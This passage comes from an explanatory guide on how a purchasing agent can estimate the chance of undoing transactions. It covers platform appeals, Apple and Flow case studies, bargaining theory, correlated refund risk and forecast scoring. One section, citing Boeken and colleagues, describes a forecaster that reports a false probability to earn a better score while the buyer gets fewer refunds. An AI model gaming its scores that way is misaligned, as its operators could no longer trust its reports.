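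Even the 35% may be unrepresentative. If platforms are more willing to send the centre posts that clearly broke the rules, mistakes make up a larger share of the suspensions it never reviewed.

We can combine these figures into a rough estimate. Suppose the internal complaint has a 30% chance of succeeding. If it fails, the platform has about a 3% chance of sending the content, and the centre then has a 35% chance of siding with the user. Even if the platform always complies, this second stage raises the total only to about 31%. If platforms also restored one in ten accounts after a default decision, the total would be about 38%. The estimate for this route therefore depends most on how often platforms act on default decisions, and we don't have that figure.

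An agent should also check the route's limits first. The centre accepts only suspensions from the last six months, doesn't handle hacked accounts, and takes 65 days on average to decide a dispute. The route can still work. After TikTok suspended a Romanian user for hate speech, the centre found that the post hadn't degraded anyone from a protected group, and TikTok carried out the centre's decision.

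### Locked out over a gift card

In December 2025, Paris Buttfield-Addison, a developer who has written more than 20 technical books, got his Apple account back only after the press took an interest. TidBITS's *Compromised Apple Gift Card Leads to Apple Account Lockout* (2025) reported that he had tried to redeem a $500 gift card from a well-known retailer. The code failed, and soon afterwards Apple closed the account, which he had used for about 25 years.

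Paris Buttfield-Addison (2025) writes that Apple's support staff wouldn't explain the decision and told him that "an additional escalation won't lead to a different outcome". A senior adviser suggested opening a new account, but Buttfield-Addison feared Apple would link it to the old one and close it too. He couldn't use Apple's system for sending files to support, because it required an Apple account. Friends who worked at Apple also tried to escalate the case, without success.

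Several technology sites covered the story, and Apple's Executive Relations team contacted Buttfield-Addison. heise online's *Apple account blocked* attributes that contact to the media reports. Apple restored the account on 18 December. The employee handling the case explained that someone had apparently already redeemed the card, probably after tampering with it. Buttfield-Addison had the receipt all along, but the people he could reach either couldn't or wouldn't act on it.

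As with the PocketOS database, the first answer turned out not to be final. But the case is very poor evidence of how often appeals succeed. Suppose a provider wrongly suspends 10,000 accounts and restores 2,000 of them after ordinary appeals. Ten of the remaining owners get into the news, and the provider restores nine of their accounts. Ordinary appeals restored 20% of the suspended accounts, and publicity restored fewer than one in a thousand. But journalists don't write about appeals that succeed the next morning, so anyone who relied on news stories would conclude that ordinary appeals never work and that publicity works 90% of the time.

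An agent should not count on publicity when estimating the chance of recovery unless the user has a large audience. It can still look for another department that can overrule front-line support.

### What recovery doesn't bring back

Recovering a hijacked account may come too late to keep its contents private. In *Handcrafted Fraud and Extortion*, Benko, Margolis and colleagues (2014) studied Google accounts that criminals had taken over by hand. In a sample of accounts that Google returned to their owners in November 2012, half of the owners regained access within 13 hours. But the hijackers took about three minutes on average to decide whether an account was worth exploiting, mostly by searching the emails for financial information, so even an owner who regained access within an hour was probably too late to stop them reading.

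Google could undo some of the damage. In October 2011, hijackers who changed an account's password also deleted large amounts of email in 46% of cases. Once Google let owners restore deleted messages, that share fell to 1.6%, presumably because deleting them no longer achieved much. But a company can't undo someone reading or copying messages. After the Instagram breach, Meta blocked further access and told users to reset their passwords, but intruders might already have seen users' private messages, contact details and dates of birth.

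A suspension can also make the user miss a deadline. If someone needs their account within ten days to apply for a job, an out-of-court decision after 65 days won't help, even if it restores everything. For that user, the estimate drops from 38% to the 30% chance from the platform's own complaint process, and that figure applies only if the platform answers in time.

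## Adjust for the other party's interests and for many requests at once

Published refund, recall and recovery rates are averages, so an agent that knows how often a deciding party has agreed in the past still has to adjust for what is different about this request. It also has to consider how many others are asking, because a shop that can afford an exception for one customer may not be able to afford it for a thousand.

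### From the average to the request at hand

Suppose again that the manager of the cheaper camera shop agrees to 60% of refund requests, so the odds of a yes are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Suppose the box was still sealed in 40% of the requests the manager granted, but in only 10% of those the manager refused. A sealed box is four times as common among the granted requests, so it multiplies the odds by four, to 6, which is a chance of about 86%. An open box multiplies the odds by 60/90, which lowers them to 1, a chance of 50%.

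The agent can apply several multipliers in a row only if each adds new information. A broken seal and a missing wrapper give the manager much the same information, so counting both would make the estimate too low.

Often nobody has records this detailed, and the agent has to reason from what the manager stands to gain or lose:

| What matters to the manager | Favours a yes | Favours a refusal |
|---|---|---|
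| Cost of the undo | The shop can resell the camera at full price | The box is open and the camera will sell for $140 less |
| Reliance on the sale | The shop has done nothing since that depends on it | The shop has ordered a replacement it can't send back |
| The relationship | The buyer shops there often | The buyer is passing through town |
| Legal exposure | The shop described the camera wrongly in writing | Someone else may have a claim to the money |
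| Precedent | The buyer has an unusual reason that few others share | Other customers will hear of it and expect the same |

Suppose that refusing to take back a regular customer's opened camera has a 50% chance of driving them away, and that they would otherwise bring the shop $100 of profit a year for four years. Refusing costs the shop $200 on average, and taking back the camera costs $140, so the manager should agree. With a tourist, the shop has no future business to lose, so the manager should refuse. But if two more customers would hear of the exception and get one too, agreeing costs $420, and the manager should refuse even the regular.

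The threat of losing future business matters throughout trade. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) describes this threat as an implicit guarantee that firms rely on because it is expensive to write contracts that cover everything and to enforce them in court. The paper cites evidence from the legal scholar Stewart Macaulay that businesses mostly rely on informal practices that are not legally enforceable. An agent that buys through a guest checkout may give up this advantage, because the manager can't see that its user has shopped there for years.

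The calculation assumes that the manager thinks like an owner. An employee who has to fill in a form for every exception may turn down the request just to avoid the paperwork. The other party's interests can therefore help show whether to raise or lower an estimate, but they are a weaker guide to how much. A good record of similar requests should usually count for more than reasoning from interests.

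### The price of consent after the purchase

The deciding party may also agree for a price. Before a purchase, the buyer can walk away, which keeps that price down. Afterwards, the buyer may have no alternative, so the other side can charge more. Economists call this the *hold-up problem*.

Klein and colleagues illustrate it with a printing press. The owner installs the press for a publisher who has agreed to pay $5,500 a day, which just covers the owner's costs. The best offer from anyone else at that site is $3,500 a day. Once the press is in place, the publisher can claim that business is bad and cut the payment to just over $3,500, and the owner is still better off accepting. If nobody else at the site wanted the press, the owner would accept anything above $2,500, which is the $1,500 daily running cost plus the $1,000 a day the press would be worth if moved elsewhere.

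Now suppose the buyer of the $740 camera could sell it second-hand for $450. A full refund is worth $290 more to the buyer than selling it, and giving that refund costs the shop $140. If the agent had asked before buying, the manager might have settled for a restocking fee of about $140, because the buyer could have gone to the other shop. After the purchase, the buyer gains from a refund at any fee below $290. Splitting the difference between $140 and $290 gives a fee of $215.

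Hold-up doesn't necessarily make a refusal more likely, because a manager who can charge $215 has more reason to agree than one who must refund in full. But the buyer gets back $525 instead of $600 or $740, so the agent should estimate how much consent will cost as well as how likely it is.

Even a party with a right to an undo is open to hold-up. Klein and colleagues note that a threat of delay can work even when a contract is clearly enforceable, because going to court takes time. A seller who owes an $800 refund can offer $600 today, and a buyer who needs to pay the rent may take it. They also use time pressure to explain why newspapers generally own their presses and book publishers generally don't, since a book can come out a little later from a press in another state but a newspaper can't wait. An agent negotiating a refund therefore shouldn't volunteer that its user needs the money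 by Friday.

### Undos that both sides want and don't get

So far we have assumed that both sides know each other's figures. In practice, only the manager knows what an opened camera costs the shop, and only the buyer knows what a refund is worth to them. The manager can exaggerate the cost to get a higher fee, and the buyer can pretend not to care much about the refund to get a lower one. If both overdo it, they fail to agree on a refund that would have left both better off.

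Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no bargaining procedure can entirely prevent this. In their model, a seller has one object that a buyer might want. Each knows what the object is worth to them but knows only the probabilities of the other's possible values. The two values are independent, their ranges overlap, and every value within each range is possible. Under these conditions, no procedure can have all four of these properties:

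1. Each side does best by reporting its value honestly, provided that the other does too.
2. Nobody who knows their own value expects to lose by taking part.
3. No outsider puts in money.
4. The object changes hands whenever it is worth more to the buyer than to the seller.

The theorem also covers haggling in which people bluff, because for any outcome that strategic bargainers would reach, one can design a procedure that gives the same outcome when everyone reports honestly.

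This applies to a refund if we treat the manager's consent as the object. The manager values it at what the refund would cost the shop, and the buyer values it at what they would gain from the refund.

In the standard example, each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Agreement is then worthwhile in 1/2 of cases. The procedure with the highest total expected gain reaches agreement only when the buyer's value is at least 1/4 higher than the seller's. That happens with probability

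(3/4)² / 2 = 9/32

or about 28%. So even the best procedure misses 7 out of every 16 worthwhile agreements. They are the ones with the least to gain, and the procedure still secures about 84% of the total possible gain. To secure all of it, an outsider would have to contribute 1/6, which is as much as the agreements are worth on average.

In this example, no procedure does better than a simple game. The buyer and seller each write down a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they settle halfway between the two. In the equilibrium that Myerson and Satterthwaite report from Chatterjee and Samuelson, a seller with value v asks for 2v/3 + 1/4, and a buyer with value v offers 2v/3 + 1/12.

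When values run from $0 to $400, the manager asks for a fee of $193 if a refund costs the shop $140. A buyer who would gain $290 offers $227, and they settle on $210. If the refund costs the shop $200 instead, the manager asks for $233. The buyer still offers $227, so there is no refund, although it would have made them $90 better off in total.

A fixed fee avoids the bluffing. Segal-Halevi and Hassidim (2017) note in *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices* that the impossibility disappears if someone else sets the price and the aim is only to reach agreements that both sides would accept at that price. With a $200 restocking fee, the buyer and the manager each say yes or no, and neither gains by lying. In the uniform example, both say yes in 1/4 of cases, not far below 9/32. But they prove that the impossibility returns, even at fixed prices, when there are several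 units or several kinds of goods. A standard fee should therefore work better for one camera than for a mixed order in which the two sides have to agree on which items go back.

The 9/32 figure is a poor base rate for real refunds because it assumes that values are uniformly distributed and that both sides keep theirs secret. A buyer who shows the manager a second-hand dealer's quote of $450 has removed some of that secrecy.

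### When several parties must agree

If an undo needs three people's consent and each independently agrees 90% of the time, the chance that all three agree is 0.9³, or about 73%. With ten people, it is about 35%.

People's answers are rarely independent, since they hear the same arguments and watch each other. The chance that all three consent is 90% if they always answer alike, and 70% if no two of them ever refuse the same request. So with three people, assuming independence can't lead an agent far wrong, provided that the estimate of 90% for each person is right. With ten people, the chance that all consent could be anywhere from 0% to 90%.

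The rule for combining the answers can matter more than the correlation between them. If approval from any two of the three is enough to undo the action, the chance rises from 73% to 97%.

When a vote requires a minimum turnout, people who don't take part can block an undo they don't oppose. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026) measured turnout in decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), which typically manage shared funds or software through votes weighted by members' tokens. In the median DAO, votes on recent proposals represented about 4.3% of the token supply. If such a group required votes representing half of all tokens, nearly every proposal to undo something would fail because of low turnout. But turnout on routine proposals is probably a poor guide to turnout in a vote about stolen money.

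### Blockchain reversals

People on several blockchains have voted on what to do about stolen money. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, so reversing a transaction that is final under its rules requires most of the people who run those computers to adopt new software.

In June 2016, an attacker drained about a third of the ether, the Ethereum blockchain's currency, held by an investment fund called The DAO. The fund's code locked the stolen ether for 28 days, which gave others time to respond. One proposal was a *hard fork*, a change to Ethereum's rules that would move the ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. No single entity, including the Ethereum Foundation, could make this decision, as Wilcke explained on the foundation's blog in *To fork or not to fork* (2016). Over 85% of the votes cast by ether holders favoured the fork, according to *A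 Pattern Language for Blockchain Governance* (2022).

Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that the fork on 20 July moved about 12 million ether to the recovery contract, and that roughly 85% of miners, who ran the computers that added transactions, were on the new version. Miners' decisions depended on one another. Members of one mining pool voted 65% against the fork, but the pool supported it because the other large pools did, and it didn't want to risk its income by mining a chain that others would abandon. When people want to be on the winning side, their consent is easier to get after others have agreed.

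The majority couldn't make the others join the fork, and some people continued the old chain, where the theft has not been reversed. *Onward from the Hard Fork* (Buterin, 2016) says that everyone who had held ether before the fork now had coins on both chains. Investors in The DAO got their ether back on the chain that most people used, which was nearly all they wanted, but the community remained split between two networks.

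Three years after the Ethereum community used a fork to reverse a large theft, a poll asked how much ether would have to be at stake for people to support a similar fork after a hypothetical hack. Of almost 14,600 respondents, 63% answered that intervention is never OK, according to The Defiant, a cryptocurrency news site. People might answer differently with real money at stake, but the poll is still a good reason not to assume that a group will grant something again because it did so once.

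Sui's validators, who run that blockchain, agreed to a reversal much more easily in May 2025. Hackers had robbed Cetus, an exchange on Sui, and $162 million of the stolen money was frozen in two of their accounts. The validators voted on an upgrade that would move this money without the hackers' signatures. According to the Sui Foundation, the proposal needed yes or no votes from more than half of the stake (the tokens that back the validators), with more yes than no. The foundation left its own stake out of the count. Validators with 90.9% of the stake voted yes, and the vote closed after two of the planned seven days. Less than 1% voted no, probably out of concern about decentralization, The Defiant reported.

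The validators had little to lose by agreeing. The hackers couldn't spend the frozen money, so no honest person had received it. The upgrade also allowed only two transactions, which may have eased fears about precedent. The money then went to a wallet that needs four of six keys to release it. Cetus, the Sui Foundation and the auditor OtterSec hold two keys each, so any two of them can do so and none can block it alone. To repay its customers in full, Cetus also drew on its own treasury and a loan from the foundation.

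In December 2025 an attacker counterfeited tokens on the Flow blockchain and moved about $3.9 million to other blockchains before validators halted Flow. Flow first planned to roll the whole ledger back to its state before the attack, according to Squiffs in *Flow Back Online After Token Drops 40% on $4M Exploit*. But that would have erased transactions that honest users and businesses had relied on. Exchanges and *bridges*, which are services that move assets between blockchains, keep records that a rollback doesn't change. Suppose an honest user had moved $1,000 from Flow to Ethereum between the start of the attack and the halt. After a rollback the user would have $1,000 on each blockchain, and the bridge would be $1,000 short.

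Alex Smirnov, a co-founder of the bridge company deBridge, publicly warned that a rollback would probably do far more financial damage than the attack. Flow consulted exchanges and bridges and dropped the plan. Squiffs's claim that a rollback would have left the $3.9 million intact seems wrong, because the money had already reached other networks, whose records Flow couldn't rewrite.

Flow's validators instead approved destroying only the counterfeit tokens, which left honest transactions in place. They still needed other parties to cooperate, because the attacker had deposited 1.094 billion counterfeit tokens at nine exchanges. By 6 January, three of the exchanges had returned 484 million tokens, or 44%, according to Flow (2026). All three had frozen the deposits in time, so returning the tokens cost them little. An exchange where the attacker had already sold some of the tokens might have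 to take a loss.

Flow put pressure on the other six exchanges. It argued that such large deposits from unfamiliar addresses should have made any exchange suspicious. Coming from a party that wanted the tokens back, this amounts to a warning about legal exposure. Flow also locked the exchanges' deposit addresses linked to the attack, so keeping the tokens was of no use to them. On 30 January, Flow (2026) announced that it had destroyed 87.4 billion counterfeit tokens.

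### A hundred orders at once

An agent that makes many purchases also needs to know whether their refunds would fail together. Suppose it places one hundred $100 orders, each with a 10% risk that the seller refuses a refund, and then needs to undo them all. The average loss is $1,000. If the refusals are independent, the standard deviation, which measures how far the loss typically strays from its average, is

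100 × √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = $300

If the agent bought everything from one seller, and every refund depends on whether that seller fails, the loss is either nothing or $10,000. The average loss is still $1,000, but the standard deviation is $3,000. A company might absorb a $1,600 loss in a bad month without trouble but be unable to pay its staff after losing $10,000.

Between these extremes, if ρ is the correlation between any two refusals, the standard deviation is

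100 × √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9 × (1 + 99ρ))

With ρ at only 0.1, it is already about $990. Placing ten orders with each of ten unrelated sellers gives about $950. Spreading orders this way helps only if the sellers are unrelated. Ten shops that get their stock from the same struggling wholesaler might fail in the same week.

Spreading the orders over several months also helps, because the agent can test the returns policy on an early one and stop buying if the refund fails to arrive. If it places all hundred orders on Monday, it will have made every purchase before it can discover the problem.

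### Insolvency and backlogs

When a seller becomes insolvent, its willingness to give refunds hardly matters. Customers waiting for money usually rank as ordinary creditors, behind lenders who hold security. If $500,000 is left to cover $10 million owed to ordinary creditors, a customer entitled to a $100 refund gets $5, and the seller's other customers with refunds due face the same percentage loss at the same time. Paying by card helps, because the seller's bank generally has to honour a valid chargeback even if the seller can't reimburse it. A seller that suddenly offers large discounts for payment by bank transfer may be short of cash, so an agent should lower its estimate of the chance of getting a refund.

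A solvent seller can also get more requests than it can handle. In the spring of 2020, airlines cancelled huge numbers of flights because of the pandemic, and passengers all asked for refunds at once. Many had a legal right to one, but airlines often pressed them to take vouchers or took months to pay. Refund times from 2019 would not have helped anyone predict this.

Backlogs can last much longer than the events that cause them. If an airline that can process 1,000 refunds a day gets 10,000 requests a day for a month, it ends the month with 270,000 requests waiting. When requests return to their normal 900 a day, the airline can clear only 100 a day from the backlog, which would take more than seven years. Doubling its capacity would cut that to about eight months. An agent should therefore ask how long the queue is now, since the average time for past refunds can be far shorter than the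 current wait.

### Requests from many agents

People who can agree to undo a deal may become stricter when too many others ask them to. In the slump after the First World War, so many buyers cancelled their orders that merchants joked about "cancellitis". Trade associations urged their members to sue every customer who tried to cancel, and some proposed agreements that would require members to do so. A merchant who might otherwise have let a good customer cancel now faced pressure from competitors to make no exceptions.

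AI agents could cause something similar by making requests take almost no effort. Suppose 100 customers a month ask the camera shop for an exception, and the manager grants 60 at a cost of $140 each, or $8,400 in total. If agents raise the number of requests to 1,000, granting 60% would cost $84,000. A manager who keeps to the old budget can still grant only 60, so each customer's chance of getting an exception falls from 60% to 6%. No single agent causes this, and an agent that studies only the effects of its own requests would miss it.

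The requests may also arrive together. If a popular shopping agent misreads which lenses fit a camera, thousands of its users will want refunds in the same week. According to TechRound, the Consumer Bankers Association, which represents US retail banks, has warned that agents could overwhelm payment dispute systems if they repeat mistakes such as duplicate orders. A forecast in a Mastercard report, also quoted by TechRound, has chargebacks growing by 24% between 2025 and 2028, to 324 million a year, even before the full effect of purchases by agents.

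Chargebacks911 adds that systems trained to recognize human shoppers can mistake an agent's methodical behaviour for fraud. This is plausible, even though the firm has a commercial interest, and it could apply to refund requests too. If a shop's software rejects anything that looks like a bot, an agent's polite, well-documented request could fail even though the same request from its user would succeed. An agent that is refused immediately should let the user make the request themselves before it concludes that the shop won't agree.

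American Express has promised to cover mistaken purchases by registered agents on its network, according to The Paypers. This gives the user compensation that doesn't depend on the seller's goodwill. It also moves the cost of a widespread mistake to American Express, which might narrow the promise if claims are expensive.

### Retaliation

A successful undo can also leave the user worse off than if the deciding party had refused. Some online shops and game platforms restrict or close a customer's account after a chargeback. Suppose a user has $600 of games on an account and wants to dispute a $60 purchase. The chargeback has an 80% chance of success, and the platform has a 20% chance of permanently closing the account. On average, the user would lose 0.2 × $600 − 0.8 × $60 = $72.

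Asking the platform for a refund first avoids most of this risk. If the platform refuses, the user may still have good reason to dispute the charge, for example if a thief made the purchase. But before filing a dispute, the agent should tell the user what else is on the account and help them save copies of whatever they can.

Shops may also be stricter with customers who often return things, so the agent should count the damage to its user's record against any return it makes without a strong reason.

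## Combine the parts into one estimate

Even a refund rate that an agent has adjusted for this seller and this request isn't yet the chance of getting the money back. The rate covers only requests that someone made, and a buyer who finds the mistake too late can't make one that counts. The seller may also agree and then fail to pay. The estimate therefore needs three factors:

P(undo) = P(notice in time) × P(agree | asked) × P(perform | agreed)

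"In time" means within the undo window, and each factor is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. When one party can undo the action alone, the last two factors are close to 1, so nearly all the risk comes from noticing too late.

To turn this chance into an expected loss from a mistake, the agent adds the cost of asking and whatever a successful undo leaves unrepaired:

Loss = P(notice in time) × a + P(undo) × u + [1 − P(undo)] × L

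Here a is the loss from asking, u is the loss that remains after a successful undo, such as postage or a month without the money, and L is the loss if the undo fails. The formula assumes that the agent asks for an undo whenever it notices the mistake.

### The two cameras, solved

All the inputs in this example are invented. Suppose the user takes 10 days on average to notice that a camera is the wrong one, and that the delay follows an exponential distribution. This means that as long as the user hasn't noticed the mistake, the chance of noticing it in the next day stays the same. The chance of noticing within t days is then 1 − e^(−t/10), or 95% for 30 days. We also assume that the manager of the cheaper shop won't consider a request after 30 days.

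The seller charging $800 agrees to 98% of return requests and pays 99% of those refunds, so 97% of requests end in a refund. The manager at the shop charging $740 agreed to 60% of requests in the earlier examples, but this buyer has opened the box and is a stranger to the shop. Suppose the manager agrees to 32% of such requests and the shop pays 94% of those refunds, so 30% of requests end in a refund. Asking costs nothing, a completed return costs $15 in postage, and a mistaken purchase that the user can't return is worth nothing.

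| | $800 seller | $740 seller |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of noticing in time | 95% | 95% |
| Share of returns honoured | 97% | 30% |
| Chance of an undo | 92% | 29% |
| Expected loss from a mistake | $76 | $533 |
| Total cost if 10% of purchases are mistakes | $808 | $793 |
| Total cost if 20% of purchases are mistakes | $815 | $847 |

Each total is the price plus the chance of a mistake times the loss it would cause. The cheaper seller has the lower total as long as the chance of a mistake is below 60/(533 − 76), or about 13%. The totals include the full price even after a refund because they assume that the user then buys a suitable camera for the same amount. If the user would give up on buying a camera instead, the threshold falls to about 12%.

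The answer depends much more on how often the manager accepts returns than on the accounting. If the cheaper shop honoured 60% of returns, it would be the better choice as long as the chance of a mistake was no more than 24%. The length of the return window also matters a great deal. If the $800 seller allowed only seven days, the buyer would notice half of all mistakes in time, and the seller would undo only 49% of mistaken purchases despite honouring 97% of returns. The chance of noticing a mistake in time is the only factor the buyer can improve without anyone's help, by testing the lenses the day the camera arrives.

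### Fallback routes

When one route fails, another may still work. Suppose a camera arrives with a fault that the seller blames on the buyer. Sellers refund 60% of such claims, and a chargeback would succeed in 50% of them. It is tempting to calculate 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80%. But the buyer needs the chargeback only if the seller refuses, and sellers tend to refuse the weaker claims, such as those where the camera has a dent near the fault. If chargebacks succeed in only 30% of the cases that sellers have refused, the total is

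0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 72%

The 50% and the 30% are compatible because chargebacks would have succeeded in about 63% of the cases that sellers refunded, which raises the overall rate to 50%.

With more routes, it is easier to multiply together each route's chance of failing, given that all the earlier ones failed, and subtract the result from 1. If the buyer would recover the money in small claims court in 20% of the cases that the seller and the card issuer both turned down, the chance of an undo is 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 78%. The expected cost of a route also depends on the chance of reaching it, since the buyer pays the court fee only in the 28% of cases that get that far.

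Often nobody knows the conditional rate. With only the 60% and the 50%, the total could be anywhere from 60% (if chargebacks succeed only where the seller would have paid) to 100% (if they succeed every time the seller refuses). The seller and the issuer look at much the same evidence, so the total is probably between 60% and 80%. One route can also close another. For example, a buyer who accepts store credit may have settled the claim and have nothing left to dispute.

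### Updating from a few requests

Suppose an agent estimates from similar shops that a shop will grant 60% of requests, then sees it grant one out of five. Five requests are too few for the shop's own 20% rate to replace the starting estimate, but they are enough to lower it.

A *beta distribution* is a simple way to combine the two. Its two parameters work roughly like counts of past agreements and refusals. Beta(6,4) has an average of 6/10, or 60%, and counts as much as ten earlier requests. To update it, the agent adds the new agreement to the first parameter and the four refusals to the second, which gives Beta(7,8), with an average of 7/15, or 47%.

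How far the estimate moves depends on the weight of the starting figure. Beta(60,40) also has an average of 60%, but its weight is 100, so the same five requests would lower it only to 58%. A weight that large is appropriate if the shops really are similar, for example branches of a chain that follows one policy. For independent shops with very different managers, even a weight of ten may be too much.

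After the update, there is a 90% chance that the shop's true rate lies between about a quarter and two thirds. An agent that reports "47%" should include this range. It should also count repeated messages about the same camera as a single request.

### Scoring the forecasts

An agent's operator can check these estimates once enough refunds have come through or failed. The most common measure is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where a refund counts as 1 and a refusal as 0. Lower is better. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, traces such scores to Brier's work on weather forecasts in 1950. If the true chance is p and the forecast is f, the average Brier score is

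(p − f)² + p(1 − p)

A forecaster can affect only the first term, which is zero when f = p. A score is called *proper* if nobody can expect to do better than by reporting the true probability.

The shop described earlier grants 90% of requests from customers who rarely return things and 30% of an equal number of requests from customers who often do. A forecaster who always predicts 60% is right on average and scores 0.24. One who predicts 90% for the first group and 30% for the second gets a better score, 0.15. Forecasters therefore improve their scores by telling customers apart as well as by getting the overall rate right.

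The *logarithmic score*, which is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, penalizes overconfidence more heavily than the Brier score does. If a refund fails, a 99% forecast that it would succeed has a Brier score of 0.98, compared with 0.81 for a 90% forecast. The logarithmic penalty doubles, from 2.3 for the 90% forecast to 4.6 for the 99% forecast. The logarithmic score is therefore the better choice where a failed undo would do serious harm. *Forecasting* recommends choosing a score that relates to the decision being made.

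Scoring becomes harder when the forecast determines what the agent buys. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) adapts an example that also applies to refunds. Shop A refunds 50% of requests and shop B refunds 25%, and the buyer goes wherever the forecast is higher. An honest forecaster sends the buyer to A and scores 0.25 on average, where lower is better, because a fifty-fifty outcome is the hardest to predict. A forecaster who falsely puts A at 20% sends the buyer to B and scores about 0.19. The dishonest forecaster gets the better score while the buyer gets fewer refunds, and nobody detects the false forecast because the buyer never tries A.

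An honest mistake can survive in the same way. If an agent wrongly thinks that a shop never gives refunds, it avoids the shop and never finds out. Boeken and colleagues discuss a remedy in which the agent chooses at random some of the time and divides each score by the probability of the choice it made. If the agent buys from the less promising shop one time in ten, each of those scores counts ten times. The forecaster then gains nothing by steering the buyer. This suits cheap, frequent orders such as printer paper, but few users would accept a randomly chosen seller for an $800 camera.

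### Undos that nobody asked for

Like the chargeback figures, refund records leave out people who never asked, and no choice of score can correct that. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of a lender, which can learn whether a borrower repays only by making the loan.

Consumer surveys show how much an estimate can leave out. In New Zealand, three quarters of consumers who took action over a problem got it resolved, according to *Consumer Survey highlights need to turn awareness into action* (2026) from MBIE, the country's business ministry. That figure excludes everyone who did nothing. Consumer Scotland, a public consumer body, reports that 8 out of 10 people with a problem took action and that only half of those got a satisfactory result.

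The Scottish figures give limits on the share of problems that an agent could get resolved satisfactorily if it always asked. The share is 40% if everyone who stayed silent would have failed, and 60% if they would all have succeeded. The true figure may not be close to the 50% among those who asked. Some people stay silent because they have a weak case, as with chargebacks, but others have unrelated reasons. Consumers with limiting health conditions, for instance, were more likely to suffer harm and less likely to seek redress, according to another Consumer Scotland paper.

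Sellers can also discourage requests without refusing any. In a company's survey reported by HomePage News, 46% of consumers said they had abandoned returns because the seller's policies made them too difficult or expensive. Only 13% of those who attempted a return had one refused because of final-sale terms or a missing receipt. An agent that can keep filling in forms when a person would give up could complete many of the abandoned returns, so those returns are relevant to its estimate even though they were never accepted or refused.

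Recording the missing requests as refusals would be a mistake. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows why, using data on 2,497 patients who had survived a cardiac arrest long enough to reach hospital. For 1,429 of them, nobody could know whether they would have recovered with continued treatment, because doctors had withdrawn life support or another fatal condition had intervened. A model trained to count these deaths as failed recoveries would mostly predict when doctors stop treatment. Similarly, a refund model trained to count missing requests as refusals would predict which customers give up.

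Three to five experts had estimated each uncertain patient's chance of recovery. Shen and colleagues found that models that ranked the known cases about equally well could give quite different probabilities for the uncertain ones. Bringing their own model closer to the experts' estimates generally made it less accurate on the known cases. Someone who has worked at a returns desk could similarly guess whether refund requests that nobody sent would have been granted. An operator should keep these guesses separate from real outcomes, since they may be wrong. For low-value items, it is better to send some of the requests and see whether they are granted.

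### When the average is the wrong summary

The average loss is a reasonable guide for many small purchases, although the spread of losses also matters if refusals tend to happen together. It is a poor guide when the user couldn't recover from the loss. Suppose a household with $50,000 in savings transfers $49,000, with a 1% chance of losing the money permanently. The average loss is $490, so an agent that considers only averages wouldn't pay $600 to remove the risk. But losing the transfer would leave the household with $1,000. If we measure the household's welfare by the logarithm of its wealth, which gives losses more weight the closer they bring someone to zero, removing the risk is worth up to about $1,900.

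One alternative is to compare worst cases, as the reversal budgets of Canonaco and colleagues do for guaranteed undos. For the two cameras, this gives the silly answer that the buyer should prefer the shop that refuses most returns, because the most they can lose there is $740, compared with $800 at the other shop. A more useful version keeps the probabilities but uses the least favourable plausible values.

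Suppose the chance of a mistake is 12%. With the inputs above, the cheaper shop costs $804 on average and the other $809. But if the agent thinks the cheaper shop might honour as few as 10% of returns, its average cost could be $821. A buyer who wants protection against a bad estimate should then pay the extra $60 for the other shop, although this costs $5 more on average if the original estimate was right.

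The agent can also use the whole range in the calculation. If the cheaper shop honours between 10% and 60% of returns, the two shops cost the same when the chance of a mistake is somewhere between 10% and 24%. Below 10%, the cheaper shop is the better choice whatever its return rate within that range, and above 24% the more expensive shop is. More research on the manager is worthwhile only if the user's chance of a mistake falls between those two figures. This seems the best way to handle a poorly known probability, because it shows whether the uncertainty affects the decision.

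### What keeping the undo is worth

A buyer who can return a camera can decide whether to keep it after trying it. Economists have a way to value this kind of flexibility, which goes back to Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. The standard case is a piece of wild land that someone could develop now or later but couldn't restore. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the value of keeping the choice open as

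E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁])

B₀ and B₁ are the future benefits of preserving and developing the land. The first term is the average result if the owner learns both benefits before choosing. The second is the best average result if the owner has to choose without learning them. The difference is never negative, because the owner can always ignore what they learn.

The user can keep the $800 camera or return it for $785 after postage. Suppose a camera that fits is worth $900 to the user and there is a 10% chance that it doesn't fit. A user who decides after trying it gets 0.9 × 900 + 0.1 × 785 = $888.50 on average. A user who has to decide beforehand keeps it and gets $810 on average. The option to return is therefore worth $78.50 if the user is sure to notice a bad fit and the seller is sure to pay. With the 92% chance of an undo from the table, it is worth about $72. At the cheaper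 shop, where the chance is 29%, it is worth about $21. The difference of about $51 doesn't quite justify the more expensive shop's $60 higher price, which agrees with the totals for a 10% chance of a mistake.

All of this value depends on information arriving in time. Similarly, OECD's *Quasi-option value* says that delaying a project gains nothing if the uncertainty can't be resolved. If the camera is a birthday present that will stay wrapped until the return window has closed, the option to return it is worth nothing, however reliable the seller is.

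Waiting to buy is another way to keep a choice open. Suppose the $740 sale were completely final and the lens maker planned to publish a list of compatible cameras next week. Buying now gains the user 0.9 × 900 − 740 = $70 on average. Waiting, and buying only if the camera is on the list, gains 0.9 × (900 − 740) = $144. Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013) splits the value of waiting into two parts. Being able to buy next week would be worth $70 even if the user learned nothing, and the list adds $74. Under Traeger's rule, the user should buy now only if doing so gains more than the $144 total.

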